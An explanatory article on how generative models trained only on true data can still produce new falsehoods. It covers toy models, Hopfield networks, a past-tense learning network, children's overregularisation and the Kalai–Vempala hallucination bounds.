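# How generative models trained only on accurate data can still produce new falsehoods

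## What counts as a new falsehood from accurate data?

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a collection of examples, such as sentences or photographs, and uses those patterns to produce new examples of the same kind. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on generative models of text, and Stable Diffusion is a generative model of images. Such models sometimes produce output that looks right but is wrong, which is usually called hallucination. One obvious cause is that the examples contain falsehoods, which the model repeats. A less obvious claim is that a model could produce falsehoods even if all its examples were true.

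MIT Sloan Teaching & Learning Technologies writes in *When AI Gets It Wrong*, a teaching page from August 2023, that generative models trained solely on accurate data "could still produce new, potentially inaccurate content by combining patterns in unexpected ways". It treats copied falsehoods as a separate problem. The group took the claim and its wording from *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate*, a 2023 New York Times article by Weise and Metz. They wrote that chatbots combine billions of patterns in unexpected ways, and so may generate something inaccurate even after learning only from accurate text. They cited no study for this. The claim is a reasonable inference from how the technology works, but testing it requires more exact definitions of "accurate" and "new".

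### What a model learns

Weise and Metz use the sentence "The New York Times is a ____", which a language model might complete with "newspaper". The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its training data contains this opening a hundred times, followed by the token "newspaper" ninety times and "daily" ten times. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it gives "newspaper" a probability of about 90% and "daily" about 10%. To write, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

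The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, therefore define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. They argue that writing one word at a time is not in itself a statistical cause of error, since any distribution over whole documents also gives a distribution over next words.

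The hundred texts in the example are a sample from the training distribution, which gives every possible text a probability. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use these ideas to define error-free training. They write p for the training distribution and E for the set of plausible texts that are errors, and they assume p(E) = 0, so every error lies outside the support. The model is a second distribution, p̂, which approximates p from a finite sample. Its error rate is p̂(E), the probability it gives to E. In these terms, the claim on the MIT page is that p̂(E) can be above zero even though p(E) is zero.

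Stated that way, the claim is almost too easy to satisfy, because most language models give every string of tokens some tiny probability and so must produce a falsehood sooner or later, as Kalai and Vempala point out. A negligible probability of falsehood can be ignored, but a larger one matters. Accurate training data also doesn't force every program to make errors. Kalai and colleagues give two that make none: one always answers "I don't know", and the other recites random passages from its error-free training data. Neither tells anyone anything new, so the interesting case is a model that goes beyond its examples.

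The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, describes false output as a natural result of how generative models are designed. The models produce output that approximates the statistical distribution of their training data, and this kind of prediction can yield false statements as well as true ones.

### Truth, completeness and proportion

"Accurate data" can mean that every statement in the data is true, that the data include every relevant truth, or that truths appear in the right proportions. People easily confuse these meanings, but data containing only true statements can still omit relevant truths or include them in the wrong proportions.

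An imaginary newspaper archive from a town of 10,000 people contains no mistakes, but it gives the birthdays of only 2,000 inhabitants. A model trained only on this archive has nothing to copy when someone asks for one of the other 8,000. The newspaper also reports every burglary and never reports a quiet night, so a model that reproduces those proportions will write about a town with constant burglaries, although each report it learned from was true. Even if the archive included all 10,000 birthdays, the mayor's might appear five hundred times and a retired plumber's once. This difference in repetition matters. Kalai and colleagues observe that large language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, whereas the only record of another person's may be a single obituary.

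The theoretical work on this subject assumes that the training data are true and, in a sense, proportionate, but not that they are complete. Kalai and Vempala imagine a world that never changes and training documents that contain only facts, drawn independently from the same distribution the model should match. The proportions are therefore right, apart from chance variation in the sample. But any finite sample of a large world will omit some true statements. The total probability of those missing statements is called the missing mass, and Kalai and Vempala's theorem depends on it. Real collections have larger gaps. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, lists gaps, systematic bias and uneven quality among the upstream sources of hallucination, and adds that privacy rules and company secrecy make the data hard to inspect.

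The claim is strongest if "accurate" means only that every statement in the training data is true. An error caused by gaps in that data still counts as new, because the data did not contain it.

### A test for recombination errors

A recombination error is a false output whose parts all appear in accurate training data, but never in that combination. Hallucination is a broader term for any plausible output that is false or unsupported, whatever the cause.

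| Output | Parts occur in data | Data are true | Combination is absent | Combination is false | Recombination error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied myth | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outdated fact | Yes | When written | No | By now | No |
| Wrong birthday | Yes | If assumed | Yes | Yes | Yes, on that assumption |
| Real author with another author's title | Yes | If assumed | Yes | Yes | Yes, on that assumption |
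| Requested fiction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Makes no claim | No |

Shao gives an example of a copied falsehood. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The joke may have come from the search results rather than the training data, but either way the system repeated a claim that already existed. Kalai and colleagues classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and distinguish them from the errors they argue can arise even from error-free training data.

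The outdated fact comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters asked four AI assistants about the news. When asked "Who is the Pope?", ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that it was Francis, according to RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025). Francis had died by then, and Leo XIV had replaced him. The combination of "Pope" and "Francis" was not new, because many articles had accurately called Francis the Pope while he was alive.

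Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Kalai's date of birth, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. The name and the dates are ordinary contents of a training corpus, but the model seems to have produced the pairings itself. This case is less certain to count as a new falsehood, because DeepSeek-V3 was not trained on verified text and somebody may have published a wrong date. In the theory's idealised setting, where the data are true by assumption, a wrong birthday would count.

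A citation that joins a real author to another author's title has the same structure. Asked when The New York Times first mentioned artificial intelligence, Microsoft's Bing chatbot cited a review of *The Human Use of Human Beings* by Norbert Wiener, which it said John R. Pierce had written for the March 5, 1956 issue. Wiener and the book are real, and Pierce was a noted engineer. But according to the newspaper's annotations, which Deccan Herald reprinted with the article, the actual review appeared one day earlier, covered a different book by Wiener, and was written by the mathematician John G. Kemeny. Bing also drew on web search, so the example illustrates the pattern but doesn't prove that training produced it.

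The last condition needs care because the same sentence can be fiction or a factual claim. ChatGPT told the reporters that James Joyce and Lenin met at the Café Odéon in Zurich in 1916. That sentence would be harmless as the opening of a short story a user had requested, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly exempt requested fiction from the falsehoods a model should avoid. As an answer to a question about history, it is a hallucination because the meeting is unsupported. It still may not be a recombination error, because the test requires the combination to be false. The newspaper first wrote that there was no evidence of such a meeting, then within a month changed this to say that the encounter "has never been confirmed".

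The test also depends on what counts as a part. If single letters count, every English sentence consists of familiar parts, and the first condition excludes nothing. It excludes something only when the parts are things like names, dates, titles and the relations between them. ChatGPT's answer to the question that Bing got wrong included a supposed 1956 article about a real conference, with a long, convincing headline that no newspaper ever printed. Whether the headline is a recombination of parts or an invention depends on whether phrases count as parts, and there is no natural cutoff for what counts.

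### False by what standard?

Researchers disagree about what an output must contradict to count as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the disagreement to three choices behind every definition, often left unstated. These are the reference world (whatever counts as true for the task), the part of that world the model could see, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. In the Pope example, "Francis" is correct if the reference world is the training data and wrong if it is the Vatican in October 2025. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies this scheme by giving models artificial worlds in which the experimenters know every fact.

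*HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, judges one main class of hallucination against the model's training data and treats agreement with the outside world separately, as factuality. This standard is hard to apply to commercial models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that, for popular quiz benchmarks, nobody has generally established that the answers are in the pretraining data.

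The two standards are closer when the data are accurate. Kalai and colleagues note that a false statement cannot be based on entirely true data, so every factual error is also unsupported by the data. But an unsupported statement can still be true. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, and a correct guess has no more support in the data than a wrong one. Generative models are useful because the new combinations they produce can be true.

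### Arbitrary and systematic facts

A model's chance of getting a new combination right depends on whether the fact is systematic or arbitrary. A systematic fact follows from a rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example 572 < 120523, which a model that has learned to compare numbers can get right even if it has never seen the two together. An arbitrary fact follows from no rule, so a model can know it only from having seen it. Their example is a made-up sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Reading other text about sandwiches would not reveal whether she did. Birthdays are also arbitrary, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

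Models also get systematic facts wrong, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Since the two models probably had similar training data, the fault in V3 was more likely in the model than in the data. A false letter count can meet all four conditions for a recombination error, yet a better model could avoid it without any new examples, whereas no such improvement would let it work out a birthday that was never recorded. Kalai and Vempala therefore limit their theorem to arbitrary facts, and note that many people would call mistakes about systematic facts reasoning or arithmetic errors, not hallucinations.

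### When the output is an image

A picture of a hand makes no claim, so it cannot be false in the way a sentence can. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a hallucination as a generated image that has zero or negligible probability under the distribution of real images.

The researchers built a dataset in which anyone can check this by eye. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and has three unmarked columns. The left column can contain a triangle, the middle column a square and the right column a pentagon, each with probability one half. This allows eight combinations of shapes, including the empty picture, and no shape appears twice in any of them. The researchers then used these pictures to train a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step.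 A small fraction of the pictures it generated contained two copies of the same shape, which no training picture did.

A generated picture can reasonably be called false if it breaks a rule that all the training images obey, provided that the rule belongs to the distribution and not just to the sample. If by chance no training image had shown a triangle and a pentagon without a square, a generated picture of that pair would be new but legitimate. With artificial shapes, the experimenters know which rules belong to the distribution because they wrote them. Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it produced hands with extra fingers. The rule here comes from anatomy and has exceptions, since some people have six fingers on one hand. The picture is wrong as a sample of the hands in the dataset, even though such a hand could exist.

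## How can true sentences be recombined into false ones?

A tiny language model can show how this happens. It predicts each word from the previous word alone, and its training data consist of two true sentences, "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of Italy". Training it means counting which words follow which. Half the sentences begin with "Paris" and half with "Rome", and either city is always followed by "is the capital of". After "of", "France" and "Italy" each appear once, so the model gives each country a probability of one half.

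When the model generates the country, the city is five words back and does not affect the result. The model therefore produces four sentences, each with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Two are the training sentences, and the other two are recombination errors, "Paris is the capital of Italy" and "Rome is the capital of France".

The share of false sentences grows with the number of countries. Suppose the data contain k true sentences of this form, one for each of k countries. The model then produces k² pairings of capital and country with equal probability, and only k of them are true. The false share is therefore 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two countries, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. It is lower when some sentences are repeated more often than others. If the sentence about country i makes up a share qᵢ of the data, the model produces that sentence with probability qᵢ², so the false share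 is 1 − Σqᵢ². If the Paris sentence makes up 90% of the data and the Rome sentence 10%, the false share is 18%. Adding more copies of both sentences in the same proportions doesn't change it.

The same model, trained on "2 is smaller than 9" and "3 is smaller than 8", again produces four sentences with probability 1/4 each. The two new ones, "2 is smaller than 8" and "3 is smaller than 9", are both true.

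The model performed the same operation in both cases. If someone replaced every word with an arbitrary code number, each training set would have two openings, a fixed middle and two endings. Nobody could tell from the codes or their counts which endings could be swapped without making a sentence false, because that depends on what "capital of" and "smaller than" mean, and on which city governs which country.

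The comparisons were true partly because of the numbers in the data. A model trained on "2 is smaller than 5" and "7 is smaller than 9" would produce "2 is smaller than 9", which is true, and "7 is smaller than 5", which is false. A better model could avoid the false one because the order of numbers is systematic, whereas the match between countries and their capitals is arbitrary.

### Memorisation and generalisation

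One fix is to give the model a longer context. If it predicts each word from the previous five, "Paris is the capital of" leads only to "France" and "Rome is the capital of" only to "Italy", so the false sentences disappear. A context of two, three or four words would not be enough, because "is the capital of" comes before the country in both sentences. The repaired model still writes one word at a time, which supports Kalai and Vempala's argument that writing this way does not in itself cause errors.

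But the repaired model can only repeat its two training sentences. The same change to the number model removes the new, true sentences "2 is smaller than 8" and "3 is smaller than 9".

| Training sentences | Context | Probability of a new sentence | Probability of a false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | One word | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Capitals | Five words | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers (2, 9 and 3, 8) | One word | 1/2 | 0 |
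| Numbers (2, 9 and 3, 8) | Five words | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the model's innovation rate, the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. If the data are entirely true, every false statement must be new, so the probability of a falsehood is the innovation rate multiplied by the share of new statements that are false. A model that only memorises has an innovation rate of zero and cannot produce new falsehoods. When a model generalises, the rate is positive, and the probability of a falsehood also depends on the facts and on how well the model separates true combinations from false ones.

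Memorisation prevents false output only if the model produces nothing when it meets a context it has not memorised. Given "Madrid is the capital of", the five-word model has no count to use, because those five words never occurred together in training. Designers of counting models often let them fall back on a shorter context in such cases. Using only "is the capital of", the model would choose "France" or "Italy" with equal probability, and both answers would be false. Rewording causes a similar problem. In "Paris, which lies on the Seine, is the capital of", the city is again too far back to affect the prediction.

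Today's language models are neural networks, which convert the context into numbers and pass these through a shared set of connections instead of keeping a separate count for every context. Training on one sentence therefore also changes the predictions for similar sentences. This allows the models to continue text that never occurred in training, but it also allows one example to interfere with another. Two much simpler networks from the 1980s show how this interference works.

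### False memories in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is designed to memorise patterns. Each of its units is either +1 or −1, and a pattern of these values could represent the pixels of a black-and-white picture. Given a damaged version of a stored picture, the network should restore the original. But all its memories use the same connections, and as *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) notes, researchers have known since the first work on the subject that storing patterns also creates unintended memories.

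Suppose the network stores three random patterns, ξ1, ξ2 and ξ3. The connection between units i and j then has the strength

wᵢⱼ = (ξ1ᵢξ1ⱼ + ξ2ᵢξ2ⱼ + ξ3ᵢξ3ⱼ) / N.

The connection between two units is positive if they agree in most of the patterns and negative if they differ in most. To recall a pattern, each unit adds up the values of all the units, weighted by its connections to them, and takes the sign of the total. This repeats until the network reaches a stable state, in which no unit changes any more, and every stable state serves as a memory.

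One such state is a majority vote, S = sign(ξ1 + ξ2 + ξ3), in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of the three patterns. A unit's values in the three patterns can form eight equally likely combinations. The table lists four, and the other four are the same with every sign reversed.

| Share of units, with reversed case | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Mixture S | Total input |
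|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | + | + | + | + | 3/2 |
| 1/4 | + | + | − | + | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | + | − | + | + | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | − | + | + | + | 1/2 |

Pattern 1 differs from the mixture only in the last row, so it matches on 3/4 of the units. Patterns 2 and 3 also match on 3/4, and each differs from the mixture on a different quarter. *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit* uses the same division into cases and notes that the mixture overlaps equally with all three patterns. The overlap is the share of matching units minus the share of differing ones, which here is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

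The last column of the table shows why the mixture is stable. Substituting the connection strengths into the sum for unit i gives

hᵢ = m1ξ1ᵢ + m2ξ2ᵢ + m3ξ3ᵢ,

where m1, m2 and m3 are the overlaps of the current state with the three patterns. In the mixture all three are 1/2, apart from small chance variations that shrink as the network grows. The input is therefore half the sum of the three pattern values, and its sign is the majority value, which the unit already has. No unit changes.

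Each extra pattern the network stores adds a little random input. With p patterns stored in N units, these additions together have a typical size of about √(p/N). For ten patterns in 1,000 units, this is about 0.1, well below the 1/2 that holds the most weakly supported units in place. The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) also state that the mixtures remain stable when the load is low, meaning that the network stores few patterns for its number of units.

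According to *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013), a mixture of two patterns is unstable because the patterns cancel out on half the units, leaving those units' values undetermined. Mixtures of an odd number of patterns are stable but have higher energy than the stored patterns. Energy falls as the network updates, and stable states sit in its valleys. In a network of N units, a stored pattern has energy −N/2 and a mixture of three has −3N/8. The false memory therefore occupies a shallower valley, but a state that starts inside it still stays there.

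The lecture notes also count these states. Reversing a pattern's signs gives another stable state, so three stored patterns allow eight mixtures, sign(±ξ1 ± ξ2 ± ξ3), and ten allow 960 mixtures of three. The notes add that it is hard to determine when the network will end up in a mixture, so we can't infer how often false memories appear from their large number.

The mixture resembles a recombination error. Each unit's value matches its value in at least two of the three stored patterns, yet the whole differs from each pattern on a quarter of the units. The network was meant only to memorise, and nothing false was stored in it. This shows that memorisation avoids new falsehoods only when the memories do not interfere with each other.

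Whether they interfere in this way depends on the design. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* constructs a set of mixtures common to a family of Hopfield models with different energy functions. But *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) examines networks in which each unit is a vector pointing in some direction, instead of a plus or minus. In simulations with 16-dimensional units, a network started in an equal mixture of three stored patterns always moved to one of the three. When the network started elsewhere and was first drawn towards the mixture, it did not stay there either.

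### A network that learned the past tense

A Hopfield network only has to recall its stored patterns, but the network that Rumelhart and McClelland described in 1986 in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* also had to handle new words. It received the sounds of a verb such as "walk" and produced the sounds of its past tense. The researchers wanted to show that a network without explicit grammatical rules could behave as if it had learned such rules.

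The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, and every input was connected to every output. Each unit stood for a sequence of three phonetic features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow. After each example, the training program compared the output with the correct past tense and adjusted the connections to every output unit that was wrong. Rumelhart and McClelland say the model received "only correct input from the outside world".

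Training began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, including "come", "go" and "give". After ten rounds the network did well on these. The researchers then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and the network began to make mistakes on irregular verbs it had previously got right. For about twenty rounds, incorrect forms such as "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger candidates than the correct past tense. The correct forms gradually recovered, and after 190 rounds on all 420 verbs the network made almost no errors on them.

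Rumelhart and McClelland explained the temporary failure with a smaller network that had eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern activates one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The general rule is to copy the first two and swap the last, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception is 1-4-7, which must stay unchanged. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, until each output unit was right about 90% of the time. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. Since 17 of these followed the rule and used the same connections, the network soon turned 1-4-7 into 1-4-8. It still gave the wrong ending more than half the time after 40 rounds, and it took 500 rounds to get the ending right nearly always.

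In the error about capitals, the one-word model lost the link between city and country because it could not look back far enough. Here, the miniature network received the whole input, and its training data contained the correct answer, but a stronger pattern overrode it.

Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the full network on 86 verbs that it had never seen. They counted a candidate past tense as a response if the network gave it a strength of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", although it also produced "weeped" and "clinged". For "sip" it produced the correct "sipped" but also "sept", which they trace to verbs like "sleep", whose past tense is "slept". Transfer between similar words produced both this error and the correct "wept".

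The network's strangest responses were "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Pinker and Prince discuss these blends in their long 1988 critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, and argue that the network builds each past tense piecemeal. It links features of the verb to features of the past tense, but has no unit for a whole word or for the verb stem to which English adds "-ed". In their simplified example, a network could learn the vowel change from "meet" and "met" and the final "d" from "play" and "played", then combine them to turn "flee" into the correct "fled". But nothing prevents it from combining changes that do not belong together. A system of rules would instead produce two complete candidates and select one.

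"Sept" fits the definition of a recombination error well. "Membled" is harder to classify because its "b" has no obvious source in the training verbs. It counts as a recombination only if the parts are the small phonetic features that the network uses.

The failure rate depends on how one treats verbs with several responses. Of the 72 unseen regular verbs, the model produced only the correct form for 48, both correct and wrong forms for 12, and only wrong forms for six. For the other six, including "jump" and "soak", it produced no response strong enough to count. Rumelhart and McClelland emphasise that the correct form appeared for 60 of the 66 verbs with any response. Pinker and Prince count every verb without a clear correct answer as a failure, which gives 24 of 72 (33%). They consider 20 of those failures seriously wrong, or 28% of all 72 verbs. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*,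 a later comparison with a rule-based program, includes the unseen irregular verbs as well and counts 37 of 86 verbs (43%) as wrong or ambiguous.

Neural networks do not inevitably produce such blends. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) tested a modern encoder-decoder network, which reads a word as a sequence of sounds and then produces another sequence. They found that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms no longer applied. However, even a better network would need "went" in its training data to learn it, because that form is arbitrary.

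Rumelhart and McClelland attribute both the successes and the errors of their network to the overlap between words. In the network, "similar patterns blend into one another and reinforce each other". They say that if verbs shared no features, the network would neither generalise nor wrongly regularise any verbs.

### Children who say "goed"

Children make some of the same errors. Many first say "went" and "came" correctly, then sometimes say "goed" and "comed", which psychologists call overregularisation. The ability behind it is useful because it lets a child who has learned the invented verb "rick" say "ricked" without having heard it.

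These errors are well known but uncommon. In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) analysed 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs in the spontaneous speech of 83 children. The median rate of overregularisation was 2.5% across all irregular verbs; the rate for "goed" in particular may differ. *Why do children say “breaked”?* (Marcus, 1996), which summarises this and related work, gives rates of 4.2% for preschool children, 2.5% for first-graders and 1% for fourth-graders. Adults make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities.

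Low averages can hide periods in which a child makes many more errors. *More overregularizations after all* (2000) argues that most children would have low overall rates even if they treated forms like "goed" as genuine alternatives. It finds substantial periods of overregularisation in three children recorded from about age two to five, one of whom had much higher rates than the others.

Marcus points out that parents almost never overregularise, so children cannot simply be copying them. Like a generative model, a child can learn from almost entirely correct examples and still produce errors that those examples did not contain. This similarity does not show that children and networks make the errors for the same reason.

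Marcus and his colleagues propose a different reason, which is that a child stores irregular forms in memory and also has a rule for adding "-ed". Remembering "went" blocks the rule, but when memory fails, the rule produces "goed". In Rumelhart and McClelland's network, regular verbs pull irregular ones towards their own pattern. If children worked that way, they should make more errors on irregular verbs that sound like many regular ones, but Marcus reports no such correlation. Nor did children's errors rise when regular verbs made up more of their vocabulary.

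The timing of the network's errors is also weak evidence about children, because it depended on the training schedule. Regular verbs jumped from 20% of the network's examples to 80% when the researchers added the 410 new verbs. Pinker and Prince found that regular verbs stayed close to half of the verbs in three children's speech. Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated the change, though they thought a child's rapid vocabulary growth might make it reasonable.

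McClelland and Patterson reply that children learn regular endings gradually and that the use of these endings depends on a word's sound and meaning, as network models predict and a uniform rule would not. Looking back on the dispute after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) write that it is not clear who won.

The comparison has another limit when applied to factual errors. A child who says "Grandma goed home" has made a grammatical mistake, but Grandma may well have gone home. The frequency of such mistakes therefore can't be used to estimate how often a language model will state something false about the world.

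Repetition matters in both cases. Marcus reports that the more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their child overregularised it, with an average correlation of −0.34 across 19 children. Rumelhart and McClelland's small network needed hundreds of exposures before it reliably produced its single exception instead of applying the general rule.

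## How often must a model that matches its data state falsehoods?

The toy models of capitals and numbers are small enough to list every combination and count the false ones, which nobody can do for a large language model. Kalai and Vempala instead prove a minimum rate of falsehood that applies to every learning method. The minimum depends on how many facts occur only once in the training data and on how closely the model's probabilities match the training distribution.

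### The assumptions

Kalai and Vempala start with a large set of plausible statements about arbitrary facts of one kind, such as who ate what for lunch. The n training documents are an error-free sample from the training distribution p, and each contains at most one of these statements.

The theorem requires false statements to greatly outnumber true ones. Its sparsity parameter, m, sets the minimum ratio at e^m false statements for every true one. For m = 20, that is about 485 million to one. A few details in a sentence can produce a ratio this large. A sentence about one person's lunch that names one of 1,000 dishes, one of 1,000 restaurants and one of 500 reasons can take 500 million forms, and at most one of them describes what happened.

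The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. Many possible worlds could have produced the same data, and the learner can't identify the actual one from the data. In its simplest form, the theorem also assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency under p, so the learner can't predict which missing facts people mention most often.

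The model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that prompts could raise or lower the rate of falsehood. A prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true completion, whereas a prompt that already contains the relevant fact leaves the model little to invent.

### Generative calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate text. A model has generative calibration if, for every group of statements to which it gives the same probability, the average probability of those statements under the training distribution equals the model's probability.

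Suppose there are only four statements, A to D, with these probabilities:

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Model 1 is calibrated because A and B average 0.3 under the training distribution and C and D average 0.2. Model 2 is also calibrated because it gives all four the same probability, 0.25, which is their average. Model 3 gives A and B too much probability and C and D too little. Its miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the group averages of the training probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). This comes to 0.4, the amount of probability the model has put in the wrong group.

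The definition of calibration applies to whole statements because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Calibration on single tokens would be a poor measure of how a model handles facts. For example, old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated for the next word but mostly produce gibberish.

Calibration alone does not determine how often a model is wrong. An exact copy of the training distribution is calibrated and never states a falsehood. A model that picks at random from all plausible statements is also calibrated, but almost everything it states is false. The theorem also assumes that the learner has only a sample of the training distribution, from which it cannot reconstruct an exact copy except by luck.

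### Estimating what the sample left out

The missing mass is the chance that the next document would contain a fact absent from the sample. Nobody can observe it directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate it, which Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. If we remove one training statement at random, it will be absent from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The share of training statements that occur once is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen statement is new relative to the rest of the sample, which should be close to the chance that the next statement will be new.

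This share is the monofact rate. Its denominator counts every training statement, including repeats. If a million statements include 200,000 facts that occur once, the monofact rate is 20%, regardless of how many distinct facts make up the other 800,000 statements. For large samples, the rate is an accurate estimate of the missing mass. According to Kalai and Vempala's version of the standard result, in a sample of a million statements the two differ by at most about 0.6 percentage points with at least 95% probability.

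Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to expect that many facts occur only once, even in training data taken from much of the web. Developers try to remove duplicate text, and in many long-tailed distributions the fraction of items that occur exactly once stays constant as the sample grows. Minutes of public meetings, for example, record many details that nobody repeats elsewhere.

### The bound

Write M for the monofact rate and C for the miscalibration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least

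M − C − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The last two terms allow for true guesses and chance variation in the sample. Suppose there are 1,000,000 training statements, 200,000 facts occur exactly once, the miscalibration and δ are both 0.05, and m is 20.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Monofact rate | 0.2 |
| Miscalibration | 0.05 |
| Sparsity term, 3e^(−20)/0.05 | 0.0000001 |
| Sampling term, √(6 ln 120/1,000,000) | 0.0054 |
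| Minimum hallucination rate | 0.145 |

With at least 95% probability, then, about one in seven of the model's statements is false, although all its training data are true.

The proof tracks how much probability the model gives to unseen statements. The training distribution gives them the missing mass, here about 0.2, and a calibrated model must give them nearly as much. Such a model can redistribute probability only within a group of statements that it treats alike, so unseen statements lose probability only when they share a group with seen ones. This loss is small on average because seen statements are few and each unseen statement has a tiny expected probability. Miscalibration can remove more, so the bound subtracts C.

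Nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. Every unseen statement has the same chance of being true, at most about e^(−m), so the model has no basis for favouring the true ones. Markov's inequality then turns these results about averages into one that holds with probability 1 − δ.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the minimum can't be much higher, by describing a calibrated model that hallucinates at close to that rate. In the example, it chooses a random fact from the training data 80% of the time and a random unseen statement 20% of the time. It never hallucinates more than 20% of the time, and its miscalibration is at most about 0.006 with 95% probability. They say that this model is neither efficient nor a good language model, but it is enough to show that calibration doesn't require a model to hallucinate more often than the monofact rate.

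The bound is consistent with an error-free model that only recites its training data. Such a model assigns no probability to unseen statements, although the training distribution assigns them about 0.2. Its miscalibration is therefore at least about 0.2, so the minimum falsehood rate guaranteed by the bound falls to zero.

The bound applies separately to different types of fact. If half of all statements about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the statements it generates about lunches. Book and article titles usually appear many times, since even an uncited paper may be on its author's CV, a university page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of the invented references users have noticed.

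Good prediction also does not by itself force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, but its average prediction loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. The increase is small because prediction loss depends on how much probability the model gives the right text, even if the model would seldom write it. Low prediction loss therefore cannot replace calibration as an assumption of the theorem.

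### Giving up calibration

If miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum, a model might avoid falsehoods by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that this works only if the model also stops producing new statements. Their results depend on the innovation rate (the share of a model's output that is new) and do not require calibration.

They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all unseen ones are equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements. At most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, so any given unseen statement that the model might produce is true with probability at most K/|U|. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, a model that innovates at all has some chance of stating a falsehood.

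Das and Srivastava also calculate how often this happens. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

With m = 20 and δ = 0.05, the factor in brackets is at least 0.99999995, so if 10% of the model's output is new, almost exactly 10% of its output is false.

The hallucination rate is also at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1, a weaker bound that holds with the higher probability 1 − K/|U|. The argument has two cases. If the model spreads probability widely over unseen statements, the few true ones can receive only a limited part of the total. If it concentrates the probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

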